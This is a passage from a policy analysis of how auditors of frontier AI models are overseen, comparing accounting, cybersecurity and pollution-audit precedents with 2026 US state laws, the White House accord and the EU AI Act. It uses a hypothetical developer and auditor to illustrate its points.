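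He admits that this is speculation. The Big Four's rate was 12% in 2020, so 8% is less unusual than it looks when compared only with the figures since 2022. PCAOB inspectors also found faults in 66% of the brokerage audits they selected in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026). This is evidence that the PCAOB has not become lax in general, but it doesn't rule out special treatment for the largest firms. A few new inspections by outsiders would settle the question better than arguments about trends.

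The board's political position has weakened. The House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished it, but the Senate removed that part. Canadian Accountant reports a 9% budget cut and a staff cut of about 5%. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026) reports that disciplinary actions fell from 51 to 37 in 2025 and fines halved to about $17.6 million. If auditors expect fewer cases and smaller fines, both terms on the left of the deterrence condition shrink.

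The PCAOB also uses the threat of publicity. It keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls secret for 12 months and publishes them only if the firm hasn't fixed the problems. On September 1, 2026, it added such criticisms to two earlier reports because the problems hadn't been fixed. The delay gives firms a strong motive to improve, but their clients may spend a year relying on an auditor whose weaknesses the regulator already knows.

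### When a reader refuses the audit

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, disciplined an auditor in 2016 without inspecting any of its files. Browsers rely on certificate authorities, companies that issue digital certificates confirming the identity of websites. These companies submit audits to show they follow the rules. Mozilla concluded that one of them, WoSign, had broken those rules, and that certificates from WoSign and a related company, StartCom, carried false dates.

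WoSign's auditor was the Hong Kong office of Ernst & Young. According to The Register (2016), Mozilla said that the auditors "failed to detect multiple issues they should have detected". Mozilla wrote on its security blog that it would no longer "accept audits carried out by Ernst & Young Hong Kong". Mozilla's later tracking entry, *Ernst & Young Hong Kong*, confirms that the ban applied to that office.

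Mozilla could do this because it decides which authorities Firefox trusts and did not depend on fees from auditors. An authority that wants Firefox users to reach its customers' websites needs an audit that Mozilla will accept, so the Hong Kong office lost a category of potential clients at once. The problem was also unusually easy to detect because one of the suspect certificates was in a public log, where outsiders could compare it with what the company and its auditor had said.

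Mozilla limited the ban to one office to avoid disqualifying a worldwide firm for the work of a few people. Similarly, it first proposed distrusting only WoSign's new certificates, because so many websites used the old ones. AI regulators will need the same restraint because there are so few qualified evaluators. They could bar Tolland from one kind of audit, or make it repeat a bad audit at its own expense, before considering a full ban.

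The hospital group could refuse Tolland's reports too, but losing one reader would have little effect on Tolland. A cloud company that sells many developers' models, a large insurer or a government purchasing office would have more influence. None of them could fine Tolland or demand its working papers, and a cloud company with its own AI models might have reasons to prefer some auditors.

### When the accreditation body skips its checks

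In January 2025 the US defence department's inspector general, an internal watchdog, published *Audit of the DoD's Process for Authorizing Third‑Party Organizations*, which examined how CMMC assessment firms had obtained their authorisation. Investigators compared the files of 11 of the 48 firms authorised by September 2023 with the programme's 12 entry requirements, and found that ten of the requirements had been properly checked.

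The Cyber AB, the programme's accreditation body, had no signed agreement and code of conduct on file for two of the 11 firms. Its chief executive thought the documents might have been lost in a move to a new computer system. For four firms, nobody had verified that the person responsible for quality control was certified. The Cyber AB had not strictly enforced that requirement, because it did not think the job needed technical skills, and the department had only stated the requirement verbally.

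The most serious weakness, which affected all 11 firms, was in how the Cyber AB checked their staffing. Each firm needed a certified assessor and a certified quality lead, either on staff or under contract. When a firm said that such a person was on its staff, the Cyber AB asked for a business email address and accepted it if it matched the firm's usual format. A matching address doesn't show that the person still works at the firm or what they do there.

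The investigators also watched government assessors examine the computers of three candidate firms. The investigators concluded that two of the firms should have failed for not meeting a rule on disabling inactive accounts. The agency conceded that one should have failed but disputed the other finding.

The inspector general does not treat the sample as statistically representative. Still, other firms probably got in the same way, because the email check was the Cyber AB's method and not a slip in one file. The audit established that the department couldn't know whether any of the firms was incompetent or had passed a contractor it should have failed.

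The department agreed only in part with the ten recommendations. When the report came out, one was closed, four had an agreed remedy that was not yet complete, and five were unresolved. The department promised to reauthorise every firm before it assessed contractors under the revised programme, and to confirm that whoever checked quality was a certified assessor. It would not commit to verifying employment records. It also declined to set up its own process for checking authorisations, arguing that the Cyber AB's compliance with ISO/IEC 17011 would be enough. At the time, that compliance was not due until December 2026 at the earliest, so it might be two years away.

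At the time of the audit, a subsidiary wholly owned by the Cyber AB certified assessors. ISACA has since taken over that work, so the organisation that examines assessors is now separate from the one that authorises their employers. This change doesn't give the department its own check, which the inspector general had asked for.

### Living on the fees of those it polices

Under its no-cost contract, the Cyber AB charges the firms it authorises. They pay to apply and again to activate their authorisation, and their agreement requires them to keep paying for the right to do assessments. An accreditation body funded this way has much the same conflict of interest as an auditor paid by its clients.

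Suppose 110 firms each pay an accreditation body $20,000 a year. Suspending one costs the body about 1% of its income, which it can easily afford. But the firm may appeal, and the legal bill could be ten times the lost fee. If 20 other firms also leave because the strictness makes the business seem too risky, the body loses another $400,000 a year. Being lenient costs it nothing until an outsider examines its files, as the inspector general did.

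An accreditation body with a monopoly still faces this conflict, because the firms can leave the programme and a young programme needs them.

The PCAOB's funding is better in this respect. Listed companies and brokerages pay a compulsory fee, so the board loses no income when it punishes an audit firm. But the government can reduce the fee, and Canadian Accountant reports that it fell by 18.4% to $306 million. A fee for AI oversight would be safer if a law fixed it for several years at a time and the overseer could not keep the fines it imposed.

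### An oversight board for AI auditors

In 2022, Raji and colleagues proposed applying the PCAOB's model to AI. An audit oversight board, either inside a government agency or as a separate public-interest institution, would monitor auditors and set the scope and standards of their work. It could make auditors rotate, forbid them from selling other services to the companies they audit, and discipline those who break the rules. It might also vet auditors before they get access to a company's systems. Because the same board would both admit and discipline auditors, it is important that somebody else can inspect it.

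They also proposed a national incident reporting system, through which outsiders could file complaints about AI systems. Regulators would use the complaints to decide whom to audit. The US drug regulator does something similar with reports of side effects, and one study found that complaints about nursing homes predicted how the homes did at later inspections. But complaints can be biased. For example, residents of poorer neighbourhoods are less likely to report bad streets, so a system that just counted complaints would send auditors to the wrong places.

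Finally, they wanted accreditation for auditors and a register of audit results, open to the public or to approved readers at least in summary.

Only accreditation has made much progress, and it mostly covers firms that certify how organisations manage AI. California has adopted a limited form of incident reporting through its law on advanced AI, which gives developers and the public a way to report critical safety incidents to the state. Nobody appears to have set up the oversight board or the register. The White House accord provides for neither, and Desai is still asking for independent quality oversight of whoever does the audits. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* describes some current proposals that would instead create a single testing organisation or have a government body approve AI systems before release. Either body would examine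 AI systems directly but would not necessarily discipline private auditors.

### What could serve as a back-check in AI

A government institute could repeat some of an auditor's tests, much as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. Suppose Tolland reports 14 dangerous answers to 2,000 requests. If the institute sends the same requests to the same version of the model and counts 20, ordinary variation could easily explain the difference. If it counts 40, the institute should ask to see Tolland's original records, because two honest tests would produce a gap that large less than once in 1,000 tries.

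Rechecking audits would not take many people, because there are only a few major developers. If the six companies released 24 models a year and the institute rechecked six of the audits, an auditor that invented results would face a 25% chance of a recheck. If every recheck exposed the invention and led to a penalty, a fine of more than $600,000 would outweigh the $150,000 gain from leniency.

Northmere would have to keep a copy of the version that Tolland tested, or Tolland could blame any difference on an update. Tolland would have to save its requests, its settings and the model's full answers during testing. Germer (2026) argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that oversight begins too late without records made at the time. The institute would also need a legal right of access to the model. If it had to rely on Northmere's goodwill, it would have the same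 reason as METR to avoid a quarrel.

Repeating a test shows whether Tolland ran it, but not whether the test was a good one. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want. The institute should therefore also let its own experts attack some models by any method they like. If they succeed where Tolland's prescribed test found nothing, the standard may be at fault.

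Incident records provide evidence that auditors and developers did not select. The US Food and Drug Administration can withdraw a food auditor's accreditation if a supplier the auditor certified is later linked to an outbreak of illness. An AI regulator could do the same if hospitals kept reporting that a certified model revealed patient records, though it would first have to find out whether the fault existed during the audit or came with a later update. This method suits frequent, visible failures, but it is almost useless for checking whether a model would help someone make a virus, because the first incident to reveal the danger could be an epidemic.

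Whistleblowers are present at every audit and can reveal what neither repeated tests nor incidents show, such as a manager's order to drop an awkward finding. If ten people know that Tolland skipped its tests and each has an independent 2% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is about 18%. In practice, the chances are not independent because colleagues influence each other, and in such a small field an employee may fear never finding another job.

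The defence department's hotline received three complaints about CMMC during the inspector general's audit, and investigators substantiated two. One was that the Cyber AB had missed its original deadline for ISO/IEC 17011. The investigators could confirm this because they had the authority to read the contract and question the people involved. Investigators for an AI hotline would need the same authority over Tolland's files, and employees whose contracts forbid them to discuss a developer's secrets would need legal protection.

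## What AI laws and pledges require of auditors

Most rules for AI auditors date from 2026, and they differ mainly in whether anyone besides the audited company has to approve the auditor. Under the White House accord and a new Illinois law, the developer chooses its auditor without needing any public body's approval. California will keep a register of auditors but will not test them before they join. In the European Union, national authorities approve auditors in advance, but only for certain AI systems.

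### The White House accord

President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, according to Mascellino. Elon Musk signed for xAI, though the government's December statement lists SpaceX instead.

The accord describes four layers of checks. First, the company sets up internal controls that monitor what its models can do during training and use, including whether they could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. An internal team then checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems found. An independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses whether the controls work. An independent board committee receives reports from the other three layers and makes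 sure the company acts on them.

The fourth layer gives an auditor some protection, because a manager who dislikes a finding cannot easily keep it from the directors. But the directors also have a duty to the company, and none of the four layers includes publishing the auditor's findings.

The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies met the government's AI task force, chaired by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for its technical safety controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, Stan reports. The companies will also "aim" to have the board committee meet by then.

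An auditor could therefore start work a month before there are any standards to audit against. The company also writes these standards itself, so it could make them easy to meet.

In September the auditor's job was to assess the controls, but the December statement, as quoted by The Jerusalem Post, has companies hiring an auditor "to monitor model safety". Monitoring is the first layer's job, and a firm that did it every day would be a poor judge of its own monitoring. The wording may just be loose, but a developer could use it to count a supplier of monitoring services as its auditor. The statement also omits the word "evaluator", so it is unclear whether hiring an organisation that tests models without auditing controls would still satisfy the pledge.

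The accord sets no test of competence, bars no particular conflicts of interest and gives no outsider the power to reject or remove an auditor. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI firms should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes its terms in much the same way. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and they could define a qualified auditor at those meetings, but the definition would then be written by the companies being audited. *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) notes that the accord also leaves room for later federal legislation.

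### Illinois requires annual audits

In July 2026 Illinois became the third state to regulate the safety of large AI developers, after California and New York, and the first to require them to hire independent auditors, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The other two only require developers to describe how they use outside assessors.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires some companies to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the Act's main section. The requirement applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting their affiliates. It takes effect for each company on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after the company first meets both conditions, whichever is later.

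That section requires the developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company decides that a model is dangerous, what it does about the danger, how it secures unreleased weights and how it handles risks from models its own staff use. It covers catastrophic risks, which the Act defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

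The Act does not set the level of danger at which a developer must respond. Northmere could decide that a model needs extra safeguards only if it can guide a complete beginner through every step of making a virus. Tolland would then check whether Northmere applied this threshold, but the Act would give it no grounds to fail Northmere for setting the threshold too high. The auditor could still catch a developer that ignored its own framework or made misleading claims about it, both of which the Act forbids.

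The auditor needs "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in the safety of advanced models. Read literally, an accounting firm that once hired such a person would have this experience, even if that person had no part in the audit. The Act also requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". AI auditors, unlike accountants, do not yet have such standards.

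The Act also does not specify to whom an auditor must demonstrate competence. In practice, the developer first decides whether an auditor is competent. The state's attorney general could later argue in court that an unqualified firm's work did not count as the required audit, which gives a cautious developer some reason to hire a firm whose record it can defend.

The Act bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make any payment depend on the audit's results. An auditor therefore cannot own Northmere's shares or earn a bonus for a pass. Because the Act does not define a financial interest, it does not clearly bar an auditor that designed the controls it examines, or one that hopes to sell Northmere other services next year. It also does not require developers to change auditors. The report must describe how the auditor manages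 conflicts and disclose any that its staff have, so readers would learn of some conflicts that the Act permits.

Under the Act, developers must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what they publish. This puts the auditor in a stronger position than the evaluators inside OpenAI, who rely on the company's agreement. But the Act mentions only materials, not interviews with staff.

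Developers may also stop the auditor from taking notes or removing copies, and require it to read documents on their premises. These restrictions make sense for files that would help someone steal a model, but they could leave Tolland with too few records for anyone to check its work later. The Act requires the developer to keep the full report while the model is in use and for five years afterwards, but does not require the auditor to keep working papers.

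In the report, the auditor must state whether the developer substantially complied, explain any material departures, assess the developer's internal controls in detail and describe the audit's methods. The report must list everyone who worked on it, and the lead auditor must sign it. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency.

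The developer redacts the report itself. It may remove only what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law, and it must generally describe and justify what it removed. The two state offices can request the report, but they are entitled only to a version with permitted redactions. If Northmere redacted the pages on how Tolland tested the model, officials might be unable to tell whether the audit was careful or superficial.

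**Removal.** No Illinois agency approves auditors or has the power to remove them. A developer that skips its audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company the Act covers, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue. The Act does not penalize an auditor for signing off on tests it never did, so Tolland's expected penalty under the Act is zero, however often the state catches bad audits. Tolland might still face a fraud claim or lose a professional licence under other laws.

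The Act protects whistleblowers who work for developers, so a Tolland employee who knew about skipped tests would have to find protection elsewhere. Large developers pay the emergency management agency's costs of administering the Act. Illinois could fund supervision of auditors the same way, but it has not given the agency that job.

In *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the law firm Latham & Watkins expects the rules on competence and independence to leave few qualified auditors at first. Traditional auditors may not understand AI safety, and safety researchers may never have carried out a formal audit. It advises developers to start looking for an auditor now, and suggests that firms with experience in cybersecurity audits or SOC 2 reports might acquire the missing expertise by 2028.

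Developers could eventually avoid the Illinois audit by following a federal rule instead. Illinois would first have to find that the rule is designed to address the same catastrophic risks, and that its requirements for audits and incident reports are at least substantially equivalent to the state's own. The White House accord is unlikely to qualify because it does not legally require developers to be audited.

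### New York City's "independent auditors"

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, forbids employers to use certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The city does not have anyone approve the auditors. Employers must also publish a summary of the results.

The city's rules define an independent auditor as a person or group capable of objective and impartial judgement on everything within the audit's scope. The rules disqualify an auditor that helped to use, develop or distribute the tool, has an employment relationship with the employer or the tool's vendor during the audit, or has a direct or material indirect financial interest in either company. The employer or the vendor may still choose the auditor and pay for the audit.

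This definition is better than Illinois's in clearly disqualifying a firm that helped to build the tool. It is weaker on competence, because someone who knew nothing about statistics could meet every condition, and the city keeps no register of auditors from which it could remove them.

The New York State Comptroller reviewed the law's first two years of enforcement in a report published in December 2025. The city department in charge had received only two complaints about hiring tools. It had looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. The staff made test calls to the city's helpline, and three-quarters of those about hiring tools never reached the department.

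The comptroller was examining how the city policed employers, so these figures do not measure how many of the bias audits were poor. Complaints are a bad way to find violations of this kind, because a rejected applicant rarely knows that software was involved, let alone whether its auditor was competent. The second review of the 32 companies, which checked the department's work, found far more problems than two years of complaints had.

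### California's two laws

On September 9, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405. Both laws regulate the people who perform audits, and neither requires a developer to have an audit, although *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) refers to the state's "new audit requirements". OpenAI supported both bills and a software trade association opposed them, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

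Both laws apply to "covered" audits, which assess the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), an earlier draft of AB 1405 covered only audits that a state law required, and at the time there were none. The final definition appears to include voluntary audits too. If Northmere asked Tolland to check the safety framework that California already makes large developers follow, Tolland would probably be performing a covered audit.

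#### Designated organisations under SB 813

SB 813 creates the title "independent verification organisation" for auditors that the state's Government Operations Agency judges to have demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. By January 1, 2028, the agency must publish what applicants have to submit and how it will judge them. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), sets no date for the first designation.

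Applicants must supply their qualifications, the tests and methods they propose to use, and any documents the agency needs to verify this information. The agency must consider whether an applicant can assess an AI system's risks and explain the basis of its assessment, whether it has staff with enough technical expertise, and whether it manages conflicts of interest. The applicant must not depend on the company it assesses for its operations or management. It may charge that company market rates, but no payment may depend on the result.

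Of these American laws, this one comes closest to accreditation, because a public body examines the auditor's competence before granting the title. How close it comes will depend on the agency, which could decide from paperwork alone because the law does not require officials to watch applicants work or set them a practical test. The agency must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know where a model's faults are likely to be, but their employers would benefit from lenient auditors.

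The agency must write procedures for suspending a designation or ending it. They have to take account of six matters:

- failure to follow appropriate standards
- material misrepresentation in an application, audit report or required disclosure
- conflicts of interest that impair independence
- inadequate documentation
- conduct that casts doubt on the organisation's integrity, objectivity or competence
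- lapses in cybersecurity

The fifth is broad enough to cover an auditor that worked honestly but kept missing serious faults. To use it, the agency would need a way to learn of the missed faults, and the law does not provide for repeat audits. Designated organisations must report each year on their methods, funding and governance, but they need not include their audit results.

Developers have little legal incentive to choose a designated organisation. Under an early draft of the law, courts would have presumed that a developer sued over harm from a certified model had taken reasonable care, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Under the enacted law, an audit that followed the state's standards is relevant evidence but does not settle the case. A certificate from any auditor, lenient or strict, is therefore worth less in court than it would have been under the draft.

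#### Registered auditors under AB 1405

AB 1405 reaches more auditors than SB 813, under which designation is optional. By January 1, 2029, the same agency must open a public register, and from that day nobody may offer, sell or perform a covered audit without being on it.

Auditors can register without taking an examination. According to the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an auditor pays a fee and supplies its contact details, any accreditations it holds, a description of its services in at most 500 words and a standard operating procedure. The procedure names the standards the auditor uses and explains the basis for any claims about the accuracy of its methods. The agency publishes this information beside a notice that registration is not an endorsement. Auditors must also show their registration number in all advertising for covered audits. Customers will see the number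 there without the notice and may mistake it for a mark of approval.

The main test of competence comes after registration, when an auditor must assign a team whose members together have the skills for the particular job, including any specialist knowledge. This rule is more precise than the one in Illinois because it covers the people who do the audit rather than whom the firm has employed in the past.

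AB 1405 also has the most detailed conflict rules of the American laws:

- An auditor may not take the job if it has a financial, business, employment or other relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. A reasonable fee for the audit does not count by itself.
- It may not evaluate a system, process or control that it helped to design, build or run in any material way.
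- Nobody may seek or accept a job with the audited company while taking part in the audit.
- Nobody who worked for the company in the previous 12 months may audit matters for which they had material responsibility there.

The 2025 draft would also have stopped auditors from joining the company they audited for 12 months after the audit. Under the final version, a Tolland employee could sign a favourable report on Friday and apply to Northmere on Monday. They are not allowed to discuss the job beforehand, but hoping for it might still affect their report.

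AB 1405 requires audit reports to disclose the audit's limits, including anything in scope that the auditor did not assess and any material gaps in the access it received. Auditors must keep the supporting documents for ten years, so someone investigating Tolland would have records to examine, which Illinois does not guarantee. The auditor gives its report to the audited company, and AB 1405 does not require either of them to publish it.

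Members of the public can report misconduct through the agency's website, and auditors may not silence or punish employees who do so. The agency may investigate these reports, and any violation is grounds for removing the auditor from the register and referring it to the attorney general. The agency must first give the auditor notice and a reasonable chance to correct the problem or contest the removal. An auditor can correct a missing disclosure, but it is harder to see how it could correct an invented test result, and the agency will have to decide what counts as a correction.

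The agency can investigate only after it receives a report, so California, like New York City, could end up waiting for complaints that rarely come. Auditors' employees are better placed to notice misconduct than New York's job applicants were, and AB 1405 protects them. The agency may also adopt further regulations, which might let it inspect files at random. AB 1405 sets no fine for a bad audit and no specific penalty for working unregistered, although other California laws may provide one.

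Licensed accountants must also register, but the law treats them as meeting its conflict-of-interest and competence rules if they comply with their own profession's standards. If the agency finds that an accountant has broken the law, it notifies the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates and reports back. The accountant could lose their licence, a heavier penalty than removal from a register of AI auditors. But the board mainly deals with accounting, and may need outside help to judge whether a language model was tested properly.

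### The year between Illinois and California

Illinois's first compulsory audits begin on January 1, 2028, a year before California has to open its register. During 2028, large developers will therefore have to hire auditors before any American state is required to list those auditors or provide a way to report their misconduct.

Even in 2029, the Illinois Act will not require auditors to be on the California register. If California removed Tolland for falsifying results, the Illinois Act would still allow Northmere to hire Tolland for its Illinois audit, though Northmere would have trouble explaining why it considered the firm competent. The two states require similar safety frameworks, so developers may want one audit to serve for both. An auditor that sold a combined audit would probably need to register in California, so the register could end up screening many Illinois auditors too.

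California's criteria for designated organisations are due on the same day that Illinois's audit duty starts. Developers could use the criteria as a checklist when choosing an Illinois auditor, but many will have chosen by then. The Illinois reports may be more useful to California, because they name the auditors, describe the methods and become public in redacted form. By 2029, California officials could read examples of an applicant's work instead of relying on its 500-word description. The first reports may come late in 2028 or afterwards, since Illinois requires developers to hire an auditor each year but does not set a date for completing the audit.

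### Virginia studies a licence

Virginia's HB 797, enacted in April 2026, directs a legislative commission on technology and science to study how the state could license independent AI auditors and to recommend legislation, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The coalition, an advocacy group that advised on the Illinois and California laws, expects Virginia's legislators to consider a licensing bill in early 2027.

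Legilist's *HB 797* (2026) instead summarises the bill as creating a framework for verification organisations. That wording may come from an earlier version of the bill, as it did in some public summaries of California's SB 813. By the coalition's account, Virginia currently requires nothing of AI auditors.

A licence could be stricter than California's register, which accepts anyone who supplies the right information. The state would check auditors before they started work and could forbid them to continue. The commission would have to decide what to check and whether to license firms, individual auditors or both.

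### Notified bodies under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, uses the system of notified bodies that Europe already had for medical devices. An organisation that wants to assess AI systems applies to the notifying authority in its country and describes the kinds of system it is competent to assess. It normally attaches a certificate from the national accreditation body. An applicant without one must use other documents to prove that it meets the requirements.

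If the authority is satisfied, it notifies the European Commission and the other member states. They have two weeks to object to an applicant with an accreditation certificate, and two months if the applicant relied on other documents. The shorter objection period gives applicants a reason to seek accreditation even though the Act does not require it.

A notified body must have permanent access to enough staff with experience of the relevant kinds of AI system, data and computing. It must be independent of the company it assesses, of that company's competitors and of anyone else with an economic interest in the system. Neither the body nor its assessment staff may help to design, develop, sell or use such systems, or offer consulting that would compromise their judgement. The provider of the AI system still chooses its notified body and pays for the assessment.

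National authorities keep monitoring the bodies they have approved. They can restrict, suspend or withdraw an approval when a body no longer meets the requirements or fails in its duties. The Commission can also investigate a body whose competence it doubts, and can suspend or withdraw the approval itself if it finds that the body falls short and the member state does nothing. None of the American laws has this second level of oversight.

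These powers cover a limited range of AI systems because providers assess their own systems for most of the uses the Act lists as "high-risk", which include hiring, education, credit scoring and law enforcement. The main exception is biometrics, such as software that identifies people by their faces at a distance. A provider of a biometric system can assess its own system only if it has fully applied recognised European standards or common specifications. Otherwise a notified body must assess the system, or a public authority for some systems intended for police and immigration services.

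The other large group is AI in products that already need an outside assessment, including many medical devices. The notified body that examines the product also examines its AI. If the hospital group bought diagnostic software built on Northmere's model, a notified body might have to assess the software, but it would not have to assess the general-purpose model underneath or whether that model would help someone make a virus.

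The rules for the listed uses were due to apply in August 2026, but amendments agreed that year postponed them to December 2, 2027. The same amendments moved the rules for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to August 2, 2028. The rules for approving notified bodies have applied since August 2025, so member states can approve assessors well before providers need them. Under the earlier medical device regulation, there were too few assessors when the deadlines arrived.

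### The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models

Developers like Northmere come under a separate part of the AI Act, which requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate those models and reduce serious risks. A code of practice published in July 2025 gives companies one way to show that they comply. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must still meet the Act's requirements some other way.

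The code asks signatories to have qualified independent external evaluators test their models for these risks, in addition to their own tests. An evaluator should have significant expertise in the particular risk and experience testing models, and should protect the model and the company's confidential information. Few people have both the expertise and the testing experience, so meeting this standard will often take a team.

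Signatories do not need an external evaluator if the model is similar to, or safer than, one already shown to be safe enough with respect to the same risk. They also do not need one if they searched early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found nobody qualified, but they must then allow for the extra uncertainty when they judge the risk. This second exception is a realistic response to the shortage of evaluators, but it could reward a company that offers unattractive terms and then reports that nobody suitable applied.

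No authority has to approve these evaluators, and none can disqualify them. The EU's AI Office supervises the developer instead. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, and it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. This power to evaluate models is closer to a back-check than anything in the American laws. If the office's experts got dangerous answers from a model that an external evaluator had found safe, the office could act against the developer, and other developers would have good reason to avoid that evaluator.

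### The rules compared

The table treats California's two laws separately, because an auditor could be registered under one without being designated under the other.

| Regime | Who may audit | Proof of competence | Conflicts barred | Who can remove an auditor | From when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Any independent external auditor or evaluator | None specified | None specified | Only the company | Hired by December 31, 2026 |
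| Illinois SB 315 | Any third party that meets the Act's tests | "Demonstrated competence", including past use of AI safety experts | Financial interests; pay tied to results | No public body | January 1, 2028 |
| California SB 813 (optional title) | Auditors the state designates | Application judged by a state agency | Dependence on the company; pay tied to results | State agency | Criteria due January 1, 2028 |
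| California AB 1405 | Registered auditors only | None to register; the team must have the skills for each job | Impairing interests, own work, job-seeking during the audit, recent employment | State agency; the accountancy board investigates accountants | January 1, 2029 |
| Virginia HB 797 | Not yet decided | Not yet decided | Not yet decided | Not yet decided | Licensing bill possible in 2027 |
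| EU AI Act, notified bodies | Bodies approved by a member state | Usually accreditation | Economic interests, design work, compromising consultancy | National authority or the Commission | December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028 |
| EU code of practice | Qualified independent external evaluators | Expertise in the risk and in testing models | Must be independent of the developer | No public body | Enforcement since August 2026 |
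| New York City Local Law 144 | Any independent auditor | None | Work on the tool, employment, financial interests | No public body | July 2023 |

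## Whether AI auditors should be accredited now

Neither California's register nor the Illinois law makes auditors prove their competence to a public body before they start work. Supporters of accreditation want somebody to check auditors' competence and independence before customers start relying on their reports. Their argument makes four claims:

1. People who rely on AI audits cannot judge how good the audits are.
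2. Cheap, lenient auditors therefore win business from careful ones.
3. An accreditation body can tell poor auditors from good ones.
4. Experts agree on enough about good AI auditing to give that body something to check against.

Only the claim about agreement on requirements is relevant to whether auditors should be accredited now. Without agreed requirements, an accreditation body would have to make up its own or settle for checking paperwork.

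Auditors are among those asking for rules. Desai wants minimum qualifications, transparent methods, disclosure of conflicts, independent quality oversight and, "where appropriate", accreditation. Another auditor of technology companies, writing for Federal News Network, thinks the White House accord needs rules for "people like me". In EY's *AI assessments* (2025), the head of the accountancy body ACCA wrote that professionals with the right skills and ethical foundation should lead the work. Desai's firm sells accredited AI audits, and accountants would like to sell more of them, so rules that kept out cheaper competitors would probably raise their income. But a firm that kept losing work to less careful competitors would ask for the same rules. The auditors' commercial interest is mainly a reason to look closely at whose qualifications the rules would accept.

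### Readers, prices and detection

The hospital group cannot see Tolland's test files and could not interpret them if it did. It also has little power to demand a better audit. According to interface, a European policy organisation, car manufacturers are usually large enough to insist on certificates from their suppliers, while small companies that build on general-purpose AI models must accept the developer's terms or not use the model. Most readers of an audit are in a similar position to the hospital group, though a government with its own testing institute is better placed.

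The claim about cheap auditors has good support from other industries, including Gujarat's pollution audits. It needs adjusting for the largest AI developers, because METR charges them nothing and cannot lose their business to a cheaper rival. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that developers either test their own models or select the outsiders who do. Developers can therefore favour evaluators that accept narrow access or broad redactions, even if every evaluator works for free.

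An accreditation body can detect poor auditors only if it looks at their work. In Gujarat and in CMMC, the entry checks missed problems that outsiders later found by repeating measurements or opening files. Accreditation that includes back-checks could probably find such problems too, but an application form and a visit arranged in advance would miss a lot.

### How far AI resembles cybersecurity

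A cybersecurity auditor usually has a stated control to check. If the standard requires two people to approve every copy of a sensitive file, the auditor knows which records to ask for, and a second auditor with the same records should reach the same verdict. The people who wrote the standard have separately tried to determine whether the control keeps thieves out, with decades of break-ins to learn from.

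Northmere's claim about its weights fits this pattern, because weights are files and people steal them much as they steal other files. Its claim about viruses doesn't fit, because nobody has a list of controls that would make a language model safe. The auditor therefore has to both decide what evidence would support the claim and collect it.

According to the *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, companies typically assess what a model can do and then whether their safeguards are adequate. The safeguards hardly matter if Northmere's model lacks the biological knowledge to help anyone do harm. Otherwise, Tolland would have to show that the safeguards hold against every way of asking, including ways nobody has thought of yet.

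No number of ordinary tests can show that. Suppose Tolland sends the model 2,000 randomly chosen requests for help with viruses and gets no dangerous answers. At 95% confidence, the true rate of dangerous answers to such requests could still be as high as about 0.15%. If users made a million such requests a year, they might get 1,500 dangerous answers. The calculation also covers only requests like those in the test, and an attacker will look for other kinds that get dangerous answers.

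The methods also have to change with the models. A question-and-answer test might be adequate for a chatbot but miss the main danger of an agent that can order materials and run laboratory software. Security auditors face new attacks too, but most of the old controls, such as requiring two approvals to copy a model's weights, remain useful.

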